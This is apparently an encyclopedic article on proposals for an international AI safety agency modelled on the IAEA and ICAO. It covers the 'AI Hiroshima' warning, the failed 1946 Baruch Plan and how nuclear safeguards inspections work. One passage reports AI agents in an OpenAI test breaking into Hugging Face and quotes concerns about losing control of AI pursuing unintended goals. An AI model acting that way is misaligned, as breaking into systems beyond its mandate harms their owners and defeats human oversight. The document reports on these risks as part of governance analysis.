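# An international agency for AI and the "AI Hiroshima" warning: what nuclear and aviation governance suggest for frontier AI

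## The warning and the proposed agency

An international AI agency would be a permanent body, set up by states, that writes safety standards for advanced artificial intelligence and, in some proposals, checks that developers and governments follow them. No such body with inspection powers exists. Supporters usually model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). They disagree about whether governments could create it before a catastrophe or would act only after one. Since July 2026, that catastrophe has been nicknamed "AI Hiroshima", meaning an AI disaster so visible and severe that governments could no longer put off binding rules. Headline writers coined the nickname from a sentence by Yvette Cooper, then the British foreign secretary.

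### Cooper's essay and interview

Cooper's sentence appeared on 6 July 2026 in *Britain’s place in the new world order* (Cooper, 2026), an essay for Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London. AI is only one of the threats the essay discusses. Cooper described a "perfect storm" of geopolitical instability, economic coercion, technological change and a ravaged climate, and argued that Britain should respond by building new alliances.

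Cooper based her argument about AI on one historical case, the US atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. With nuclear technology, she wrote, "international agreement came only after the world saw the terrifying power" of it at Hiroshima and asked what would happen if it fell into the wrong hands. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns World Cannot Wait for 'AI Hiroshima'* also quotes her next line, "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act." She told the Guardian in an interview that AI would become the dominant foreign policy issue of the next two years. Her concern there was people using AI as a weapon. According to GMX's *Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper warns AI poses 'Hiroshima' threat without global rules*, she listed hybrid threats (hostile acts by states that stop short of open war), state-backed criminal groups, extremists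 and terrorists.

Her request to the United States and China was fairly modest. She wanted London to take the lead and build a consensus with them on safety principles and standards, as the Polish news agency PAP reported in Nasz Dziennik's *Apel o globalne reguły w sprawie AI* (2026). Britain had some claim to the role, having hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. But the same essay contains the line "We should no longer expect the US to play the role it once did", and The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules* pointed out that shared rules on AI become harder to get if Washington is giving up its old job as referee. Eleven days after the essay came out, President Xi Jinping presented a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, as China's channel for working with Southeast Asian, African and Latin American countries.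 Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) discusses the announcement, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* treats it as part of a Chinese ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI.

The press reports of the essay and the interview mention no agency or treaty. A consensus on principles and standards could mean an unenforced communiqué or a binding code with inspectors, and the quoted passages don't make clear which Cooper wanted. They also don't specify which AI systems the standards would cover or what would happen to a country that refused them.

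Cooper has since left the post, and her government has become somewhat more specific. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked for urgent international agreement on four "guardrails", set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). First, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Third, independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. Fourth, the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The third guardrail comes closest to an inspecting agency, though the announcement does not specify who would appoint the experts or whether a developer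 could turn them away.

### Advice and prediction

People use "AI Hiroshima" to make two different claims, which are easily confused. Cooper advises governments to agree rules before a disaster. The other claim is a prediction, published four months earlier at the same institute. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argued that rapid progress towards global rules may become possible only once the consequences of inaction are too serious for governments and companies to ignore, and that a crisis is the most likely way for that to happen.

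Wilkinson and colleagues start from the interests of the main players. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has no incentive to constrain them by treaty. China cannot accept a treaty that lets outsiders examine confidential model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) or its companies' training methods. Middle powers worry about losing access to the technology and have grown less keen on strict rules. Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis would reduce these obstacles by shortening the time for decisions and weakening the players who would otherwise use a veto. They cite past disasters as support, including the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

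The advice to regulate before a disaster and the prediction that governments will act only after one can both be true. An engineer may advise a town council to raise the flood wall before the river floods, yet expect it to do so only afterward. Her forecast doesn't weaken her advice, and may even explain why she gives it. Different evidence would also count against each claim. The prediction would be wrong if the United States, China and others signed binding rules on frontier AI without a disaster first. A voluntary code or a narrow agreement would not refute it, since Wilkinson and colleagues accept that limited coordination in narrow areas is already possible. The advice would be wrong if early rules turned out worse than late ones, for example because officials had misjudged where the danger lay and committed everyone to the wrong precautions.

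If, as Cooper says, agreement on nuclear technology came only after Hiroshima, then the rules arrived after the disaster, which fits the prediction. Cooper offers this history as something to avoid repeating, but a pessimist can take it as typical of how governments behave.

Wilkinson and colleagues say explicitly that crises are not desirable, and they recommend preparing for one by drafting treaties in advance for governments to use and giving safety institutes a formal mandate to respond. That work would be useful whether or not the prediction is right. But officials who take the prediction as settled may stop negotiating in the meantime and so help make it come true.

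The disasters also differ in kind. Hiroshima was a deliberate act by a government at war, using a weapon that worked as its makers intended. A disaster caused by Cooper's malign actors would be reasonably similar. Wilkinson and colleagues also include malfunctions, such as an autonomous weapon that misidentifies its target, and the loss of human control over a system. Rules against misuse would mostly concern who can get hold of a capable model, while rules against malfunction would have to cover how companies design and test one.

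### Frontier AI and national borders

The proposals mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Only a few developers make them, in large part because training one takes so much computing power, or "compute". The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, estimated that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million over the preceding decade. It expected the next generation of models to use perhaps ten times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4, then among the most capable. Which models count as "frontier" therefore changes over time, and a treaty that had fixed its threshold at GPT-4's abilities in 2023 would by now cover many ordinary models.

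Many harms from AI stay within one country, and national law can deal with them. British courts can handle a biased hiring tool in Leeds, for example. Frontier models are harder to contain because customers reach them over the internet. A criminal in Minsk can use a model trained in California to attack a hospital in Lyon, and French regulators may have little power over anyone involved except the hospital. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and no authority can recall the copies. Some of the possible damage would also spread across borders by itself. Wilkinson and colleagues mention engineered pathogens and dependence on a few suppliers, where a simultaneous failure at the major AI providers could bring down banking, healthcare and food distribution in many countries.

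There is also an economic reason for an agency. A government that slows down its own developers bears the full loss of business and perhaps of military advantage, while everyone shares the added safety. If a rival's developers carry on regardless, the slowdown may add very little safety. Each government can reason this way and end up doing less than all of them would prefer, which is the usual argument for any international body.

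### What an agency might do

The current idea of an "IAEA for AI" dates from 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), nuclear weapons were the obvious comparison for officials and technologists who were looking for one. Within months, leading AI scientists had signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI among global priorities. In May 2023, three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their agency would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability or compute. The following month, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only the UN's member states could create one.

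States founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites and account for the material there, which the agency calls safeguards. ICAO is the UN agency that sets standards for civil aviation, and it grew out of the 1944 Chicago Convention. It audits how well governments apply its standards and leaves the regulation of airlines to national authorities.

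An agency for AI could take on any of four jobs, and they ask very different amounts of the states that join.

The lightest role is to assess evidence, which the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already does. In September 2026 it published its first thematic brief, on AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own), after agents in a test by OpenAI had broken into the online platform Hugging Face. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on how people could lose control of an AI system. This could happen if the system has a goal that its makers did not intend, it can act on that goal, and nothing in its surroundings stops it. Findings like these may change minds, but no government or company has to act on them.

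Setting standards goes further, because a standard tells developers what to do. That same month, twenty countries and the European Union called for exploring an international body that would set and enforce standards, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026). Enforcement is the most important part of that proposal. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests making market access conditional on compliance, which could enforce standards without on-site inspections.

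It matters a great deal whom outside inspectors examine. They could examine the developers directly, much as IAEA inspectors visit nuclear plants. Or developers could prove to their own national authorities that their systems stay within agreed limits, as the Noema article proposes, and an international agency could then audit those authorities, as ICAO does. Guterres has not publicly chosen between these arrangements. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked for a multilateral framework by next year with what The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) paraphrases as "independent, credible oversight". Either arrangement would fit that description.

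The most demanding job for an agency would be deciding which models a company may train at all. *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary by a former British defence secretary for the London defence institute RUSI, argues for an outright prohibition. He writes that superintelligence now worries him more than nuclear war does. Neither the IAEA nor ICAO has the power to license or forbid in this way. The IAEA does not license reactors, and the promise not to build bombs comes from a separate agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). ICAO cannot ground an airline. So when OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that their proposed agency should be able to restrict how companies deploy their systems, they were asking for more power than the IAEA has. The Elders, a group of former statesmen and women founded by Nelson Mandela, seem to have had this gap in mind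 when they judged that no existing agency has the mandate and expertise for the work. They wanted the UN's International Law Commission to draft a treaty for a new one.

### How an argument from precedent works

All these comparisons share a form, and it helps to write it out:

1. An arrangement worked for some earlier technology.
2. It worked because the technology, and the states concerned, had certain features.
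3. AI and today's states have those features too.
4. So a similar arrangement would probably work for AI.

Most of the difficulty is in steps 2 and 3. The IAEA can do its work partly because a bomb needs particular kinds of uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and which inspectors can measure. If that is why nuclear inspection works, the comparison holds only to the extent that AI depends on something equally scarce and measurable. The usual candidate is the specialised chips that supply compute. ICAO's standards matter to governments partly because airlines need permission to land abroad, so a country with a poor safety record can find its airlines shut out. An AI company can reach foreign customers without physically entering their countries. Noema's proposal about market access is in effect an attempt to create a similar need for permission by law.

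*America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), answers sceptics by listing shared threats that rival states have managed to tackle together, including ozone depletion, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. The list is a good reply to anyone who thinks rivals never cooperate, since one real example, however different from AI, would be enough to refute that claim. It is a much weaker guide to how likely cooperation on AI is, because estimating that would also require counting the attempts that failed and asking what made the successes easier. In the ozone case, a fairly small number of companies made the harmful chemicals and could develop substitutes, whereas nobody is offering a substitute for frontier AI.

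A companion piece, GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, instead draws the lesson that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime. It argues that they start with narrow, practical steps and build outwards, as they did with civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance. For AI, it suggests starting with a shared deadline of about 72 hours for reporting incidents. Nuclear weapons don't fit this pattern well, since governments began in 1946 with a plan for complete international control, which failed.

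Cooper's use of Hiroshima is also an argument from precedent, and it depends on the claim that the shock brought agreement. It eventually did, but the IAEA was founded twelve years after the bomb, and the NPT opened for signature only in 1968, after five countries had tested nuclear weapons.

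## After Hiroshima: the failed plan for international control of atomic energy

Cooper's history is right that no group of governments had agreed to limit atomic weapons before August 1945, but several people had already tried to start that discussion. They failed largely because the weapon was still a secret.

### Warnings before August 1945

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) summarises the memorandum he prepared for Roosevelt, in which Bohr predicted an arms race and asked for a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security. He didn't explain who would check compliance, in what order steps would be taken, or what would happen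 to existing weapons. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made a good impression, but Roosevelt came away wondering whether he was a security risk. The following month Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and to have officials look into Bohr's activities, in case he leaked anything to the Russians.

A group of project scientists in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, tried again in June 1945. In what became the Franck Report, they warned the US government that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust any later agreement would need. They wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island. The government's scientific advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

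Some senior officials had similar worries. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, told the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended sharing basic science and setting up international inspection. Stimson raised the problem with President Truman in April 1945, but his ideas remained vague. For a time he thought the United States might trade information about the bomb for liberal reforms inside the Soviet Union, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a complete misunderstanding of what the Soviets wanted.

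None of this led to negotiations. The press and most legislators knew nothing about the bomb, and the few officials who did know were busy ending the war and arranging the peace. The Soviet Union had learned a good deal from its spies but had been told nothing officially, and at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 Truman avoided telling Stalin clearly about the programme. So governments had not considered an agreement and rejected it before Hiroshima. The bombing revealed the weapon to the public and also showed what it did to a city. An announcement after the first test, in New Mexico that July, might have started talks too, though there is no way to know.

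### From the bombing to a UN commission

Talks began soon after the bomb became public. On 15 November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control, arguing that the bomb was uniquely destructive, that there was no adequate military defence against it and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, took the proposal to Moscow in December. He had earlier hoped that the bomb would help him bargain with the Soviets, and became more cooperative when it didn't.

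The Soviet government had put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, but it surprised Byrnes by agreeing to a UN commission. It insisted on one change, that the commission answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, in matters affecting security. Most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States. On 24 January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima, the General Assembly set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The Assembly told it to propose ways of sharing basic science, keeping atomic energy peaceful, eliminating atomic weapons and protecting states that complied against those that cheated.

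The United States now needed a plan to put to the commission. Byrnes gave the job to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, partly to stop Congress from taking over atomic diplomacy. The committee passed the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public body that generated electricity. Oppenheimer was the physicist, and the other three were executives at a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric.

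Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) worked for more than seven weeks on *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and toured the uranium plant at Oak Ridge and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. They recall that they at first expected only to list some options with their strengths and limits, but ended up agreeing unanimously on a single plan.

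### Why the consultants gave up on inspection alone

The consultants began with the obvious scheme, in which states would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check that they didn't. They spent some time trying to make it work.

The first difficulty was that peaceful and military atomic energy use much of the same equipment. A reactor built for power can also make plutonium, and a bomb programme needs the same uranium mines and refineries as a civilian one. If states may do all of this for peaceful purposes, an inspector at a mine sees nothing illegal. Whether the mining is legal depends on what the owner intends to do with the ore, and the inspector has only the owner's word for that.

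Inspectors would therefore have to check every stage of every route from ore to weapon, and know as much as the engineers they were watching. Methods were changing fast, and inspectors could not search effectively for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by passing it as a gas through porous barriers. The inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants doubted that able scientists would take such a dreary job. They also expected Americans to dislike foreign inspectors as much as anyone else would.

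The consultants saw rivalry between nations as the central problem. Every government would want its own uranium and plants, for industry and as a reserve in case of war. Its neighbours would grow suspicious, which would give them a strong reason to start secret work of their own. The consultants thought no amount of ingenuity would make inspection reliable under that pressure.

### An authority to own the dangerous activities

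The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. The authority would run the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. The rules would prohibit anyone else from doing any of these things, for any purpose.

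Inspectors would then have a much easier job, because any uranium mine a government opened on its own would break the rules, whatever it said the ore was for. The consultants called such a violation a "red light". It would also give early warning, since a country starting from an illegal mine would still need years to build a bomb.

The plan relied on there being relatively few places to watch. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium is useful for making explosives only in combination with it. Rich deposits of either occur only under special geological conditions. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that the problem would be vastly harder if clay or iron could be used instead of uranium.

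The rest of the field would be open to countries and companies, which could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, under licence, operate power reactors on fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority would first "denature" this fuel by adding another isotope, a different form of the same element, to make it unsuitable for bombs. A government that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. Making the fuel would also generate power, so the Authority's plants would produce about half of all atomic electricity.

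The consultants also planned for the arrangement's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that no country would have a decisive lead if that happened. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know what it intended and could use the plants on theirs. The Authority's own scientists would also do leading research, so it would keep up with the field better than a body that only did police work, and would probably be the first to hear of an easier way to make a bomb.

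Denaturing proved a weak point. Within weeks of the report's publication, the idea was attacked by other scientists and by General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, although he had signed the letter recommending the report. The consultants had admitted that a determined country could remove the added isotope with a large engineering effort, and later experience has not supported even this limited confidence in denaturing. Without it, the power reactors they had classed as safe would have counted as dangerous, and the Authority would have had to run or closely supervise nearly the whole industry.

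The consultants left two political questions open. According to the Department of Energy, they deliberately avoided discussing punishment because they didn't want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. A Los Alamos National Laboratory account also describes the plan as depending on cooperation between the two powers. The consultants also declined to say when the United States should give up its bombs. They reasoned that the order of the steps might determine whether countries accepted the plan, but not whether it would work once they had. Setting these questions aside made sense as engineering, but it left diplomats to resolve the hardest part of the problem.

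### Baruch's version

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan at the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Truman soon regretted the choice. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he spent the spring of 1946 revising it. In his speech to the new commission on 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the idea of an international authority and added what he called "an international law with teeth in it".

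Baruch proposed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants or interfering with its work. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to use its veto to protect an offender. Baruch thought there would be no time for long debates, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

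Several American critics, including Acheson, considered the veto a distraction, because the only serious response to a great power breaking the treaty would be to threaten war, and other countries could do that with or without a Security Council resolution. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates in New York privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Baruch had made so much of it in public that he had little room to compromise. The Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes at the UN and did not want to give up the veto, its one sure protection there.

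The timing of disarmament mattered more. Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after nations had agreed on a system of control, put it into operation and set the punishments for violations. An early step would be a survey of uranium and other resources, including those inside the Soviet Union. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviets held two cards, American ignorance of their uranium supplies and of their scientific progress. The United States was asking to see both before it decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have collected the information and then withdrawn, having given up very little.

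It is less clear how much of this was Baruch's own doing. The consultants had also put control of raw materials first, and according to the letter accompanying their report, the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. The Department of Energy's historians count enforcement as Baruch's one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he reduced the Authority's role in mining and refining to leave more to private industry. On the sequence of disarmament, he mostly spelled out an answer that the consultants had avoided giving.

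### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons and would destroy all stocks within three months. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, they would also have six months to pass laws against violations. Each country would set its own penalties, so a government that broke the ban would have to prosecute itself. Measures to check compliance would come after the ban, and the veto would stay. By August, according to another press report, *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko was saying that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

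Each side had a reasonable objection to the other's timetable. Baruch's required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own work while the United States still had atomic bombs. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs with no way of knowing whether the Soviets were building some. A compromise would have needed many small steps of roughly equal value to both sides, which were hard to find when the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union had only a programme to build one.

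The bombs in dispute were few. An American war plan of January 1946 assumed that 196 were available, but there were only about seven. Secrecy was so tight that even Truman had no clear idea of the total.

The Soviet position shifted slightly that autumn. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, traces the change through cables from Stalin's personal files. In October a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a suggestion by the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to propose permanent inspection bodies, but these would have sat under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, had also told one of Baruch's aides privately in October that his country wanted to pursue its own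 policies without outside interference or control.

At the end of December 1946, the commission voted ten to none for a report that included Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but UN Security Council records show that the commission's chairman sent the report to the Council on 31 December.) The plan still had to get through the Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The Council asked for a second report in March 1947. By then the plan was effectively dead, although delegates kept debating it into 1948. After more than three years of talks, the same dispute over prohibition and enforcement was still going on in the UN General Assembly.

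### From deadlock to treaty

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, surprising most American intelligence officers and military planners. The chance of a central atomic authority had probably gone by early 1947, but after the test there was no reason to pretend it remained. A LessWrong post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, dates the end of that chance to the test itself. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and later agreements were much less ambitious.

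| Date | Event | Time since Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| January 1946 | UN Atomic Energy Commission created | under 6 months |
| August 1949 | First Soviet atomic test | 4 years |
| December 1953 | Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech | 8 years |
| July 1957 | IAEA founded | 12 years |
| June and August 1963 | US-Soviet hotline, then partial test ban | 18 years |
| July 1968 | NPT opened for signature | 23 years |

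In his Atoms for Peace speech, President Dwight Eisenhower suggested that the nuclear powers contribute some of their material to an international agency, which would make it available for electricity, medicine and farming. The IAEA grew out of that proposal. It did not take over any country's mines, plants or bombs. States still ran the dangerous activities themselves, and outsiders inspected some of them. The consultants had rejected a similar arrangement as hopeless in 1946.

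The agreements of 1963 followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within ten months the two governments had set up a direct communications link and, together with Britain, signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Binding agreements came much faster than they had after Hiroshima, even though nobody had used a nuclear weapon in the crisis. The crisis was not the only cause, because test-ban talks had been going on since 1958 and people in many countries were alarmed about fallout. The treaty also allowed underground tests, which both sides carried out.

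Meanwhile the arsenals grew. Zaidi and Dafoe put the number of atomic bombs at fewer than 20 in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and, with hydrogen bombs included, over 10,000 by 1959. The American stockpile alone peaked at about 31,000 in 1967. Britain had tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, let all five nuclear powers keep their weapons, with only a general promise to negotiate disarmament. By then diplomats were trying to stop a sixth country from building a bomb, whereas in 1946 they had been discussing how to get rid of a handful of bombs before a second country made one.

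### Why international control failed

One explanation for the failure is the American terms, and it has some merit. Under the proposed timetable, the Soviet Union would have taken most of the early risk, and Baruch's fight over the veto used up goodwill for little gain. Some historians doubt that the offer was sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one view that Baruch designed it as a propaganda ploy, and they conclude that by the middle of 1946 the US administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control. The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a 1970s study by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls the plan "an early, serious attempt". Both descriptions may be fair, since the consultants seem to have been sincere and some of the officials who took over their work were not.

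Better terms might still have failed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American bombs either. Gromyko was speaking long after the events and had a reputation to protect, but his account fits the cables and what Sobolev said in private. Holloway reads the Soviet proposals as an attempt to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly while appearing reasonable. Historians still know less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, which leaves some doubt about these conclusions.

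American officials had their own reasons to prefer failure to a bad deal. The US army was going home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and the bomb seemed to offset the Soviet advantage. Many in Washington also expected the American monopoly to last for years, so they saw little urgency in trading it away. Groves thought the Soviets had only poor uranium ore and would need a revolution in extraction methods to use it. As late as 1948 he compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

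Mistrust made these problems worse, and some of it had a basis that goodwill could not have removed. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have revealed the locations of Soviet factories and bases to the only country that then had atomic bombs. A scheme that kept those sites hidden could have missed a secret bomb programme. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any form of monitoring could have satisfied both governments.

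They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, so removing one would probably not have changed the result. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as military parity between the two powers or Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945. They also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock might have led to a different outcome. Even so, Stalin's decision looks like the most important cause, because he made it before there were any American terms to reject. But he was responding to an American bomb that Washington had no intention of giving up first, so the two governments' choices can't be neatly separated.

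### What Hiroshima caused

The bombing ended the secrecy and put international control at the top of the diplomatic agenda within months. It also made it respectable to propose that a UN body own the world's uranium, an idea that would have sounded absurd a year earlier. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that other circumstances also helped. A terrible war had just ended, governments were already creating new institutions such as the UN, and the atomic scientists had become famous and were campaigning hard. A similar shock in a more ordinary year might have achieved less.

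Hiroshima also pushed countries to seek their own bombs. Stalin began a crash programme the same month, and Britain restarted its own project. The destruction could also be taken as a reason for no country to have such a weapon. Governments on both sides said so, but acted as if their own countries needed one quickly.

So Cooper's "only after" is chronologically correct but suggests too direct a connection. The agreement that people demanded because of Hiroshima failed. The IAEA and the NPT came later, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had large arsenals and a shared interest in keeping other countries from acquiring them. Hiroshima may have been necessary for those later agreements, though one case can't prove it, but it was not enough to produce them. The bomb had also given its owner an obvious advantage. An AI disaster that revealed a similar advantage, such as a devastating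 and successful attack, could push rival governments to build the same capability before they agreed to control it.

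## How nuclear inspection works

Most countries have joined the NPT and signed a separate safeguards agreement, which gives the IAEA its legal right to inspect. The IAEA had safeguards agreements of some kind in force with 191 states by mid-2025.

### The bargain in the NPT

The eleven articles of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divide members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, however advanced its industry.

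The non-nuclear states give up more than the five nuclear-weapon states. They promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them, and they accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons but promise not to hand any over or help other countries get them.

In return, the non-nuclear states keep what Article IV calls an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Members that can help others with equipment, materials and know-how promise to do so, especially in developing countries. All members promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. Any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto a change to these terms.

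Inspection is unequal too. The five nuclear-weapon states don't have to accept any, though each has volunteered some civilian sites for the IAEA to choose from. They did this partly to calm fears that inspection would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The IAEA learns nothing from these visits about how many bombs the five have.

The treaty also bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. A government that wants to buy a reactor therefore has a reason to let inspectors in.

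A member can leave the NPT fairly easily. It must give three months' notice and describe the "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk, but nobody has to agree with its reasons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they broke no NPT promise by building bombs.

Unlike the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, the NPT lets governments enrich uranium as long as they declare the plant and the material. An inspector who finds an enrichment plant must therefore check whether the government declared it and whether all the uranium is still there.

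### How much material, and how fast

The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out. It includes material that would be lost during manufacture, so it is more than the weapon itself would contain. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes a common interpretation of it as roughly enough for one bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki. A more advanced design could use less.

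Inspectors also have to detect a loss soon enough for governments to respond. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) sets a detection goal for each kind of material, based roughly on how long a state would need to turn it into metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
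| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The times in the third column assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Even so, a well-prepared government that stole plutonium metal could have the parts ready weeks before the one-month goal ran out. An advisory group proposed the original goals in 1977. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group meant them as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements.

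### Declaring and measuring

Safeguards start with the state's own accounts. The government sets up a national system for tracking nuclear material, tells the IAEA what it has and where, and supplies the design of each plant. Inspectors visit to check that the plant matches the design. The IAEA then divides the plant into "material balance areas", zones small enough for the operator to measure everything that enters, leaves or stays inside.

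The operator keeps a running ledger for each zone and periodically, often once a year, measures everything on hand. Inspectors compare the ledger with the reports that the government has sent to the IAEA. They then check it against the material itself by counting and weighing containers, measuring the radiation coming from them, and sending small samples to the IAEA's laboratories.

Measuring everything would take too long, so inspectors choose a random sample large enough to give a set chance of catching a theft. The 2001 glossary lists two detection probabilities in use, 90% and 20%. Inspectors also try to keep false alarms to 5% or less, since each one leads to an investigation of people who may have done nothing wrong.

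The IAEA lists several ways a state might try to deceive inspectors. An operator could falsify shipping records, replace real fuel rods with dummies, or borrow material from another plant during an inspection. Checking records would not expose the dummy rods, so inspectors take their own measurements.

### Seals and cameras

Inspectors can't stay at every plant all year, so before they leave they may seal a container or a reactor and set up cameras to record movements near the material. Nobody can open and refasten the seal without leaving traces. On the next visit, inspectors check the seal and review the pictures. If they find no tampering with either, their earlier measurement of the material still holds and they don't need to repeat it. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge".

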